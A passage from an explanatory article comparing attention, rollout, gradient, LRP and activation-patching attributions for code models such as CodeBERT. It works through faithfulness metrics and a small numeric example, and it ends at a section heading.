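# Are attention scores faithful explanations of code models? Attention, gradient and patching methods compared

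## Code models, attributions and the meaning of faithfulness

Code models are neural networks trained on source code, usually together with comments and documentation in ordinary language. Developers use them to find defects, describe what a function does and complete unfinished code. Code models give answers without explaining them, so researchers have devised methods that assign each piece of the input a number, called an *attribution*, that estimates how much it contributed to the answer. Attributions based on attention weights require the least extra computation, because the network already computes these weights to produce its output. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, and patching methods copy internal values from one run of the network into another to see whether the output changes.

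Tools tend to show the result as a heat map, with the highest-scoring tokens in the strongest colour. A programmer who sees the dangerous line of a function highlighted most strongly will probably trust the map. They would be assuming that the network used the highlighted tokens, which may be false even when the map looks sensible.

### Three tasks

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *CodeXGLUE*, set out ten benchmark tasks for code, and three of them matter here.

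*Defect detection* asks whether a piece of code contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The Devign dataset contains 27,318 C functions from two open-source projects, QEMU and FFmpeg, each labelled by hand as vulnerable or not. One short function, `av_fft_init`, reserves memory with `av_malloc`, keeps the address in a variable `s`, and releases the memory with `av_freep` under one condition. Its label is "vulnerable" because it can leak memory. Small models do not perform well on this task. CodeBERT, a common baseline, reached 62% accuracy on Devign, while a program that always answered "not vulnerable" would be right about 54% of the time.

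In *summarization*, the model writes a sentence describing a function. For example, the Python function `matchall` takes a text and a list of patterns, searches the text for each pattern and collects the matches. Its documentation reads "Scans through a string for substrings matched some patterns", and the model should produce a similar sentence from the code alone.

*Completion* means predicting what comes next. For example, if a Python file breaks off at `for ind , ( F_s_ind , feature ) in`, the right next token is `enumerate`.

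A detector produces one probability, so the output to explain is clear. A summary is a string of words and a completion can run to a whole line, so anyone computing an attribution for these must first choose which word or token to explain. The scores for `enumerate` may differ from the scores for `zip`, which comes two tokens later.

### From tokens to an output

Before a model processes code, a tokenizer splits the text into *tokens*, common fragments that may be shorter than a word. *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* (Steenhoek, Sharmin and colleagues, 2023) shows `malloc`, the C function that reserves memory, split into the two tokens `mall` and `oc`. Getting a single score for a name like this requires combining the scores of its tokens, which Steenhoek and colleagues did by averaging them.

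The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in CodeBERT), and passes it through a stack of *layers*. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the vector equals the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the *residual stream*.

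A layer has two parts. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. The attention part moves information between positions, and it consists of several *attention heads* working in parallel. At position i, a head computes

hᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼW

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, W is a matrix that the model acquired in training, and aᵢⱼ is the *attention weight* that position i gives to position j. The weights for one position lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, which makes them look like shares of importance. But the formula has two factors. The weight settles how much of position j comes across, and W settles which part of its vector that is. A head can put a weight of 0.9 on a semicolon and pass on almost nothing, if W maps the semicolon's vector close to zero. And from the second layer on, xⱼ no longer stands for token j alone, since earlier heads have already mixed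 in material from other positions.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by one more matrix to get *logits*, raw scores for every token in its vocabulary or, in a detector, for each of the two classes. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) that, leaving aside a rescaling step, a logit is a sum of contributions from heads and feed-forward blocks, because these only add to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore give attributions to heads and layers as well as to input tokens.

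Two model designs recur in this literature. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) built *CodeBERT* as an *encoder*, a model in which every position can give weight to every other, before or after it. In training, they masked 15% of the tokens and had the model restore them. A special token begins the input, and its final vector represents the whole input for classification. To make a defect detector, researchers replace the token-restoring output layer with a classification layer and continue training on labelled functions, which is called fine-tuning. CodeBERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a single function yields 144 tables of attention weights, and the design gives no basis for choosing which to display.

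A *decoder* generates text by predicting each token from those before it, and each position can give weight only to itself and to earlier positions. Lu and colleagues trained a decoder called CodeGPT that is about as large as CodeBERT. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the decoder-only design is also standard in GPT, Gemini and Claude. CodeBERT cannot write a summary on its own, so Lu and colleagues attached a six-layer decoder to it for that task. In a decoder, every later position can give weight to the first token, while the last token can receive weight only from itself. Heat maps that total the attention each token receives are therefore biased towards early tokens, regardless of the code's content.

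Most published tests use models of about 100 million to 8 billion parameters, because attention and gradient methods need access to a model's weights, which the owners of closed frontier models do not release. Steenhoek and colleagues left out GPT-4 for this reason. Esmaeili (2026) demonstrates *TokenScope*, a tool that displays attention during code generation, on open Qwen models of 0.6 and 1.5 billion parameters.

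### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to a human, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A heat map over code is plausible to the extent that it matches what a programmer or a label marks as important, and faithful to the extent that it matches what the model used.

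*Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (Rahman, Ceka and colleagues, 2023) shows that a code model's prediction can depend on variable names that don't affect what the program does. A CodeBERT detector gave the function `av_fft_init`, which contains a leak, a 0.9493 probability of being vulnerable. The researchers then renamed the variables `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` to `out1`, `dst0` and `out0`, names that the detector associated with safe functions. The probability fell to 0.2270, although the program behaved exactly as before and still had the leak.

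For the renamed function, a heat map that highlighted `out1`, `dst0` and `out0` would be a faithful explanation of the verdict "not vulnerable", because those names flipped the verdict. A security expert would instead point to `av_malloc` and `av_freep`, where Rahman and colleagues locate the cause of the leak. A map that highlighted those two calls would look far better, but it would leave out the names that changed the model's answer. Variable names are *spurious tokens* in this task, meaning that they have no bearing on the correct answer, whether or not a model relies on them.

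The experiment is less clear evidence about the original verdict, because the renaming removed three names and added three others at the same time, so the fall from 0.95 to 0.23 could come from either change. Rahman and colleagues also renamed variables at random across whole test sets, which had little effect. CodeBERT's F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1, stayed at 0.61 on Devign and slipped from 0.36 to 0.32 on a second dataset, Big-Vul. When they drew the new names from the five most typical of the opposite class, F1 dropped to 0.52 and 0.21. On average, then, the damage seems to come mostly from adding misleading names rather than from removing the original ones.

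This matters for tests of newer models too. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that detectors still lose performance when someone renames variables or reorders code without changing its meaning. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) tests fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek detectors similarly, replacing parameter and function names with random strings. A model could pass that test and still rely on particular names, much as CodeBERT did.

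An explanation can also be plausible but unfaithful. Steenhoek and colleagues imagine a snippet that reserves ten bytes for a buffer, prints the buffer's size, and then accesses `buf[11]`, which is out of bounds. A model might flag the snippet because of the harmless `printf`. A heat map that highlighted `buf[11]` would then look right to a reviewer but misrepresent the model's reason for flagging the code.

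Asking programmers whether a heat map looks right therefore cannot settle whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human-made labels, because these record what a model *should* use and because an explanation has to work for wrong predictions as much as for right ones. They don't accept better performance by the people who use an explanation as evidence of faithfulness either. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the maps that highlight content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights in every map were random.

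Their strict rule makes research on code harder, because labelled bug lines are the most convenient reference available. Comparing attributions with bug lines is still worthwhile. If a detector's attributions miss the bug lines, either the detector ignores the bug or the attributions are wrong. Both are worth knowing, but the comparison can't be used to determine which is true.

### Deletion as the yardstick

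There is no record of how a network reached its output, so faithfulness has to be judged another way. The usual method is *ablation*, which means removing or neutralising a token or an internal part, running the model again, and measuring how much the output changes. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, argue for it by distinguishing cause from correlation. A high attention weight on a token shows only that the weight and the prediction occurred together, but if removing the token shifts the prediction while everything else stays the same, the token made a difference.

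Researchers often treat the result of deleting tokens as ground truth, but it is a proxy. Deletion can produce code unlike anything in training, and when two tokens carry the same information, the model can still use one if only the other is deleted. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all current tests of faithfulness as proxies, with results that can vary by task and model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that heat maps also assume that different parts of the input contribute independently. They propose judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes-or-no property, since any explanation simplifies the model and will fail on some inputs.

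Two of the standard measures come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Let p(x) be the probability the model gives to its own prediction on input x, and let r be the tokens the attribution ranks highest.

- Comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r). A large drop means that the model needed those tokens.
- Sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone). A small drop means that those tokens were nearly enough, so here a low value is the good one.

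Suppose a detector gives a function a 0.95 probability of being vulnerable. The probability falls to 0.40 without the five top-ranked tokens and is 0.90 with only those five. Comprehensiveness is then 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05, both good scores.

The values depend on how many tokens are removed. DeYoung and colleagues use two conventions. The first removes as many tokens as human annotators marked on average, so a test meant to exclude human opinion still depends on human annotations. The second removes the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens in turn and averages the drops. They also report scores for a random ranking. Any published score should be compared with that baseline, because deleting half of an input will disturb most models whichever tokens are chosen.

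A third measure uses the whole ranking. The researcher deletes each token on its own, records the change in output, and computes the rank correlation between these changes and the attribution scores. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. This takes one extra model run per token, or 500 for a 500-token function. The correlation also includes brackets, commas and other tokens with almost no effect on the output. Their order is more or less arbitrary, which can lower the correlation even when the top few tokens match in both rankings.

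DeYoung and colleagues scored attributions for the same movie-review classifier by agreement with human markings and by deletion, and the two measures ranked the methods in opposite orders. Attention agreed best with the words people had marked, at 0.417, compared with 0.259 for random scores. Gradients followed at 0.385, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the input, got 0.280. On comprehensiveness, the deletion measure, LIME led with 0.187, ahead of gradients at 0.142 and attention at 0.129. That measure somewhat favors LIME, which builds its scores from altered inputs. The attention scores came from a single layer on top of the network rather than from a transformer's heads. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in the same benchmark, LIME came first on both measures.

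## How attention, gradient and patching scores are computed

Attention, gradient and patching methods often score the same token differently because they measure different quantities. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) distinguishes methods that observe a running network, such as attention and gradient scores, from methods that intervene in it, such as patching. Each method also leaves out part of the computation, and these gaps account for many of the disagreements.

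### A worked example

A small invented example shows how the methods differ. A defect detector classifies a C function from one position, the readout position, where a single attention head collects information from three of the function's tokens: `strcpy`, which copies a string without checking whether it fits, a variable called `len`, and a semicolon. In a real model, each token would pass on a long vector. Here it passes on a single number, its *value*, which is the amount it would add to the "vulnerable" logit if it had all the attention weight.

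| Token | Weight a | Value v | Contribution a × v |
|---|---|---|---|
| `strcpy` | 0.2 | +3 | +0.6 |
| `len` | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| `;` | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions sum to a logit of 0.4. `strcpy` pushes the detector towards "vulnerable" and `len` pushes it away. The semicolon has most of the attention weight but contributes nothing to the logit.

### Raw attention

Raw attention uses the weights themselves as scores, so the semicolon comes first with 0.7.

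A real model has many tables of weights, and anyone using raw attention has to choose a layer, a way of combining the heads and a set of rows. A common score for token j in one layer is

rⱼ = Σₕ Σᵢ aₕᵢⱼ

where aₕᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j in head h. This is the total weight that token j *receives*. A narrower version keeps only the weights given by the readout position.

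The attention weights that a token *gives* sum to 1 in every head, so adding them up would produce the same score for every token. *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (Pintore, Piras et al., 2025) contains a formula that sums over the wrong index in this way. Taken literally, it would give every token in CodeBERT a score of 12, one for each head, at any layer. The paper's results for the first and last layers differ, so the program used presumably adds up the weight each token receives.

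Choosing which layer's attention weights to use involves a trade-off. In the first layer, each position's vector still represents one token, but CodeBERT applies eleven more layers before making its prediction. In the last layer, the weights at the readout position affect the prediction almost directly, but by then each vector mixes information from many tokens. Pintore and colleagues computed scores from both layers. They included the first because LineVul, a detector built on CodeBERT, uses it to flag suspicious lines.

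Papers also differ in how they turn token scores into line scores. Pintore and colleagues add up the scores of the tokens in a line, whereas Rahman and Sharmin (2022), in *Explaining CodeBERT's prediction for Vulnerability Detection using Markov chain and Integrated Gradient*, average them. Adding favours long lines. For example, a line of twenty tokens with 0.01 each scores 0.20, while a line of four tokens with 0.04 each scores 0.16. Averaging ranks the shorter line higher, at 0.04 against 0.01.

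Raw attention requires no computation beyond an ordinary run of the model, but the weights must be kept in memory. For an input of 512 tokens, CodeBERT's 144 attention tables hold about 38 million weights. The method ignores the value vectors, the feed-forward layers and everything later layers do with the attention output.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, devised attention rollout to deal with the mixing of tokens in deeper layers. The method traces the weights back to the input tokens as follows:

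1. In each layer, average the tables of all heads into one table A.
2. Replace A with Â = 0.5A + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
3. Multiply the tables together from the last layer to the first: R = Âₗ · … · Â₂ · Â₁, where l is the number of layers.

The identity matrix represents the residual connection, which carries a position's existing vector past the layer unchanged. The factor of 0.5 makes each row sum to 1 again. The readout position's row of R contains a score for every input token.

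In the worked example, which has only one layer, rollout assigns 0.5 to the readout position itself, 0.35 to the semicolon, 0.1 to `strcpy` and 0.05 to `len`. Rollout and raw attention therefore rank the other three tokens in the same order.

Suppose an earlier layer is added in which the semicolon's position gives a weight of 0.6 to `strcpy` and 0.4 to itself, and every other position gives all its weight to itself. Step 2 turns these weights into 0.3 and 0.7. Information from `strcpy` can now reach the readout position directly, with a share of 0.1, or through the semicolon, with a share of 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.105, so `strcpy` gets 0.205 in total. The semicolon drops to 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245. Rollout has corrected for the mixing between positions, but the semicolon still ranks first because the calculation leaves out the value vectors.

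Abnar and Zuidema give the time complexity as O(d·n²) for a model with d layers and an input of n tokens. This is correct for a single row, which needs one vector-matrix multiplication per layer. For CodeBERT with 512 tokens, this is about 3 million scalar multiplications, far fewer than the model performs.

The equal split between attention and the residual connection is an assumption, since the real proportions depend on the lengths of the vectors. It has odd effects in deep models. With 12 layers, the route through only the residual connections gets a share of 0.5¹², or about 0.0002, even though the original token vector, apart from rescaling, is still one of the terms in the residual stream after the last layer.

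*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) criticizes rollout for leaving out the values and the feed-forward parts. It cites earlier work in which transformers performed surprisingly well after researchers replaced the learned attention weights with fixed patterns. If that holds generally, much of what a model has learned lies in the parts that rollout omits. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses the method but defines "influence" as the propagation that the rollout matrix encodes, not how the model's vectors actually change from layer to layer.

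The rollout formula also doesn't include the predicted class. As *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out for image classifiers, rollout gives the same scores whichever class has the highest logit. A heat map for "vulnerable" would therefore be identical to one for "not vulnerable". Rahman and Sharmin tried to fix this for CodeBERT. They started from the readout position's weights in the last layer, worked down through the model with the same half-and-half rule, and weighted the result by each token's integrated gradients score, which does depend on the class.

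Rollout has further problems in decoders. Abnar and Zuidema tested only an encoder, and warned that rollout in a decoder would favour early tokens unless users first corrected for how many positions can attend to each token. *AtMan* (2023) describes an adaptation for models that generate text, which appends the target answer to the prompt and collects attention only from the answer's positions. This adaptation produced large artifacts at the last two patches of each input image, perhaps because positions cannot attend to later ones. Rollout would have the same problem when used to explain a code completion.

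### Norm-weighted attention

The simplest way to bring the values back in is to multiply each weight by the length of the vector that it applies to. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed the score

nᵢⱼ = ‖aᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ)‖

where f(xⱼ) is the vector at position j after the head has transformed it, and the double bars stand for length. A long vector changes the head's output more than a short one. In the worked example, `strcpy` gets 0.6, `len` gets 0.2 and the semicolon gets 0.

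The example of a semicolon with a large weight and an empty value resembles what Kobayashi and colleagues found in BERT, the language model that CodeBERT's design is based on. In BERT, separators, full stops and commas tend to combine large weights with short vectors. Across all tokens, vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around the average for a head. More frequent words tended to have shorter vectors, but word frequency had almost no relation to attention weight.

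This takes little extra compute because the model already computes the transformed vectors. A length has no sign, so the score of 0.2 for `len` doesn't show that `len` makes a "vulnerable" prediction less likely. The score also covers one layer at a time, and a long vector may point in a direction that later layers don't use.

### Gradient times input

Gradient methods start from the output and so are specific to a class. The gradient of a logit with respect to a number in the input is the rate at which the logit changes when that number changes slightly. Tokens are not numbers, so researchers use the token's input vector instead. They multiply each entry by its gradient and add up the products:

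gᵢ = Σₖ xᵢₖ · ∂f/∂xᵢₖ

where xᵢₖ is the k-th entry of token i's vector and f is the output to explain. This takes one forward pass through the model and one backward pass, which is the procedure that training already uses to compute gradients.

In the worked example, if we treat the values as inputs and hold the attention weights fixed, the gradient with respect to each value is its weight. The scores are 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for `strcpy`, −0.2 for `len` and 0 for the semicolon.

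Holding the weights fixed is a simplification, because in a real model they depend on the input too. A softmax turns the head's raw attention scores into weights, so a higher raw score for one token takes weight away from the others. If sⱼ is the raw score of token j, the gradient of the logit with respect to it is

∂f/∂sⱼ = aⱼ · (vⱼ − f)

For the semicolon, that is 0.7 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.28. Slightly more attention to the semicolon would lower the logit because it would take weight from `strcpy`. So an empty token can affect the output, but a gradient method captures this effect only if the gradient passes through the softmax.

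A more general weakness is that gradients measure only the effect of very small changes to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is the attribution, although the output is 1 only because of x. Similarly, a detector's confidence might be so high that a small change to any one token doesn't affect it.

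*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) reports that gradients are also noisy in deep networks. For most methods, the paper explains the logit rather than the probability. With a single logit and gradient times input, this choice doesn't affect the ranking of tokens within a function, but it does affect comparisons between functions, because the gradient of a probability p contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.05 at p = 0.95.

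### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with flat regions by adding up gradients along a whole path rather than taking one at the end. The path is a straight line from a *baseline* x′, a neutral input, to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the ReLU example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

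Integrated gradients satisfies *completeness*, meaning that its attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′). A program approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, computing a gradient at each, and completeness provides a check on the result. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of f(x) − f(x′), although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. With 50 steps, integrated gradients takes about 50 times as much computation as gradient times input.

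In the worked example, with a baseline of zero for every value and the weights still fixed, the scores are again 0.6, −0.2 and 0, which add up to the logit of 0.4. The path makes no difference here because the logit is linear in the values.

The scores depend heavily on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero vector for text, while Pintore and colleagues mention a sequence of padding tokens, the filler that brings short inputs up to a fixed length. If a padding token has a value of +1, the scores become 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4 for `strcpy`, 0.1 × (−2 − 1) = −0.3 for `len` and 0.7 × (0 − 1) = −0.7 for the semicolon. They sum to −0.6, which satisfies completeness because the logit is 0.4 for the input and 1 for pure padding. The semicolon now has the largest score in magnitude, and it counts as evidence against a vulnerability. Both sets of scores are valid, since the first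 accounts for the difference between 0.4 and a baseline logit of 0, and the second for the difference between 0.4 and a baseline logit of 1.

An all-zero vector and the points along the path aren't tokens, so the model has to process inputs it wasn't trained on. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the zero vector is not a valid text input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero naturally represents a word with no importance.

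The straight path is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths from the baseline to the input also satisfy completeness, and that the only original requirement they may fail is symmetry, the rule that two interchangeable inputs with equal values get equal scores. Another method, which averages over every order in which the inputs could switch from baseline to real value, meets all of these requirements but can still give different scores. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients credits the whole output to x₁, while the averaging method credits half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call a preference between the two answers somewhat subjective. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom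 and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give new sets of requirements that only integrated gradients meets. These mathematical properties don't establish whether the scores match what a particular detector used.

### AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and distributes it backward through the network, one layer at a time. It divides each unit's share, called relevance, among the units that fed into it. In a layer that only adds up weighted inputs, each input gets relevance in proportion to its contribution. The total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer, so that the token scores add up to the output score.

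A transformer also multiplies values by attention weights, applies softmax and rescales vectors, and LRP's standard rules don't suit these operations. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions for transformers applied LRP's rules only inside the attention blocks. Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP to cover the whole model, with these additional rules:

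- Where the model multiplies a weight by a value, each of the two gets half of the relevance.
- Where softmax turns raw scores into weights, raw score sⱼ gets sⱼ · (Rⱼ − aⱼ · Σₖ Rₖ), where Rⱼ is the relevance of weight aⱼ.
- Where the model rescales a vector, relevance passes through unchanged.

AttnLRP's softmax rule does not conserve total relevance. Softmax still gives every token an equal weight when all the raw scores are zero, and the rule assigns part of the relevance to this default behaviour instead of to any token.

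In the worked example, AttnLRP splits the contributions of 0.6, −0.2 and 0 equally between the values and the weights, so each set gets 0.3, −0.1 and 0. The softmax rule then assigns the semicolon's raw score, s, a relevance of s × (0 − 0.7 × 0.2), or −0.14s. So AttnLRP can give the semicolon some relevance, whereas gradient times input with fixed weights gave it none. The amount depends on the raw scores, which the example doesn't specify.

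Computing the scores takes about as much compute as a single backward pass, far less than deleting tokens one at a time. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes a closely related version as gradient times input, with modified rules for the backward pass.

AttnLRP can give different scores for the same function, depending on how a programmer wrote it. You et al. show this with the product x₁ · x₂ · x₃ for the inputs 2, 3 and 4, which equals 24. AttnLRP splits the score of each multiplication equally between its two factors, so the inputs score 6, 6 and 12 if the program computes (x₁x₂)x₃, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes x₁(x₂x₃). Setting any one input to zero removes the full 24 either way. You et al. confirmed the effect in small image classifiers that used attention without softmax. Softmax prevents this regrouping in standard attention, so it is uncertain how much the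 problem matters for a model like CodeBERT.

### Activation patching

Activation patching requires a second input that resembles the first but leads to a different output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs of the model:

1. The *clean run* processes the original input and saves the model's activations, which are its internal values.
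2. The *contrast run*, which they call the corrupted run, processes the second input.
3. The *patched run* processes the second input again, but overwrites one activation with the saved value from the clean run.

The score for that activation is the share of the gap between the two outputs that the patch closes:

recovery = (y_patched − y_contrast) / (y_clean − y_contrast)

Zhang and Nanda recommend using the difference between the logits of the two competing answers as y. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original output.

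In the worked example, the contrast input could be a version of the function that uses `strncpy`, which takes a maximum length. If `strncpy` has a value of +1 and everything else stays the same, the contrast input's logit is 0.2 × 1 − 0.2 = 0. Copying the value of `strcpy` into the contrast input raises the logit to 0.4, a recovery of 1. Copying the value of `len` gives a recovery of 0 because `len` has the same value in both functions, even though it lowers the logit by 0.2 in each.

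Patching therefore finds only what differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with two prompts about the countries that Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead. Patching between them can locate the parts of the model that distinguish the two politicians, but not the parts that determine that the answer is a country. Integrated gradients has the same limitation if the twin is its baseline. `strcpy` then gets 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4 and the other two tokens get 0.

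Patching the input is trivial, since copying in the vector of the only changed token recreates the original function. The method is more useful deeper in the model, where it can show which heads and layers carry the difference. In a late layer, though, restoring the saved activation can restore the output without showing where the model detected the difference, because that activation already includes the effects of all the earlier layers.

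Heimersheim and Nanda show that results can also depend on the direction of the patch. Copying clean activations into the contrast run tests whether a part is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while copying contrast activations into the clean run tests whether it is *necessary*. For example, a detector might flag a function only if one head finds an unchecked copy and another finds a fixed-size buffer. If the contrast function has neither, restoring one head in the contrast run has no effect because the other condition still fails, but disrupting either head in the clean run removes the flag. The pattern would be reversed if either finding were enough on its own, so a study that patches in only one direction can miss both heads.

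Each patching score takes a separate run. CodeBERT has 144 heads, so testing them all on one pair of functions takes 146 runs, and testing every head at each of 500 positions takes 72,000. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) note in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* that attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation, needs only two forward passes and one backward pass but can misjudge the importance of layers.

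The results also depend on how researchers make the contrast input. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a token for a similar one with adding random noise to its vector. When the language model GPT-2 XL answered factual questions, noise produced peaks in the feed-forward layers two to five times as high as swaps did. Zhang and Nanda prefer swaps because noise can disrupt the model in ways that ordinary inputs never would. Swapping can be difficult in code because the replacement must have as many tokens as the original, or the positions in the two runs won't line up. A tokenizer may well split `strcpy` and `strncpy` into different numbers of tokens.

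### Two ways to remove a semicolon

Ablation is the usual test of whether any of these scores is faithful, but "removing a token" can mean several things. One option is to set the token's value to zero and leave its weight in place. Another is to delete the token, in which case the softmax shares its weight out among the remaining tokens. After the deletion of token k, the logit in the worked example becomes

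(f − aₖvₖ) / (1 − aₖ)

Deleting the semicolon gives 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33. The semicolon contributed nothing but took up 70% of the weight, so deleting it gives `strcpy` far more influence. The table compares the scores with the effects of both ablations.

| | `strcpy` | `len` | `;` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Rollout, one layer | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
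| Integrated gradients, zero baseline, fixed weights | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Patching from the `strncpy` twin (recovery) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in logit when the value is set to zero | −0.6 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Change in logit when the token is deleted | −0.65 | +0.27 | +0.93 |

When the test is deletion, raw attention has a rank correlation of 1 with the size of the three tokens' effects, and integrated gradients has −0.5. When the test is zeroing, the two correlations swap, even though the model and the scores are the same. Even where attention ranks the tokens correctly, the heat map could easily mislead a reader, because the bright semicolon looks like a reason for the verdict "vulnerable" but deleting it makes that verdict stronger.

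A claim that one method is more faithful than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the ablation, including what replaced the token and whether the attention weights could readjust. Abnar and Zuidema, for example, replace each token with a marker for an unknown word, which still occupies a position and can receive weight. If the marker received the semicolon's full weight of 0.7 and had a value of +0.5, the logit would be 0.75, which matches neither ablation in the table. For activations inside the network, Heimersheim and Nanda consider it slightly more principled to substitute the average over a dataset than zero, because zero has no special meaning there.

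The choice of ablation also affects how attribution methods rank in real models. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) compares complete removal of the top-ranked tokens with a softer ablation, which randomly blanks out parts of every token's vector in proportion to its score. The paper reports how often each measure rated a real attribution above a random one on text classifiers. With complete removal, integrated gradients did best of five methods, at 43%, and DeepLift, a relative of LRP, came fourth at 37%. With the softer ablation, DeepLift came first at 56% and integrated gradients fourth at 52%. Two random rankings would each win about half the time, ties aside, so even the softer ablation separated real attributions from random ones only weakly.

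Studies of LRP variants conflict in a similar way. Achtibat et al. replaced tokens cumulatively, in order of their scores, and found AttnLRP more faithful than CP-LRP, an older variant that holds the attention weights fixed. You et al. removed one token at a time and found that CP-LRP scores matched the effects of removal better than AttnLRP scores did. Achtibat et al. tested LLaMA 2 on film reviews and Wikipedia text, while You et al. tested BERT on film reviews, so the different models may explain some of the disagreement.

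## Experiments on whether attention explains predictions in language models

The dispute over attention as an explanation began in 2019 with text classifiers that used an older design than the transformer. Most of them used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer then weights the hidden states, adds them up and passes the sum to a classifier. The worked example above also had one attention head and one readout position, but here every hidden state already contains information from the surrounding words.

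### Do high weights mark the words that matter?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained such networks on ten datasets, from film reviews to hospital discharge summaries. They compared each word's attention weight with its gradient and with its leave-one-out score, the change in output after deleting the word. For the BiLSTM, the average correlation with attention ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out, depending on the dataset and class.

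The arbitrary order of unimportant words could account for some of this. But such noise should also have reduced the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, which was still higher than either measure's correlation with attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

Attention's correlation with gradients was much higher with a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, ranging from 0.48 to 0.84. Part of that rise comes from how Jain and Wallace computed the gradients. They held the attention weights fixed, so when the encoder doesn't mix information between words, each word's gradient contains its attention weight as a factor. Leave-one-out doesn't have this problem, and its correlation with attention also rose, by about 0.375 on average.

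Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the highest attention weight in a trained classifier to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. As a control, they did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Removing the highest weight usually had the larger effect, but in 84 to 90% of documents neither removal changed the class. The evidence for a topic or a rating is often spread over several sentences, so losing one of them may not change the prediction.

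They then removed attention weights one at a time from the top of a ranking until the predicted class changed. Ranking by attention often needed fewer removals than a random order, but usually more than ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. In ten of 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals for more than half of the documents. In the models without an encoder, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better.

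Both experiments therefore show that attention identifies important vectors fairly well when each vector still represents one word, but much less well once a recurrent network has mixed them.

### Different weights, same prediction

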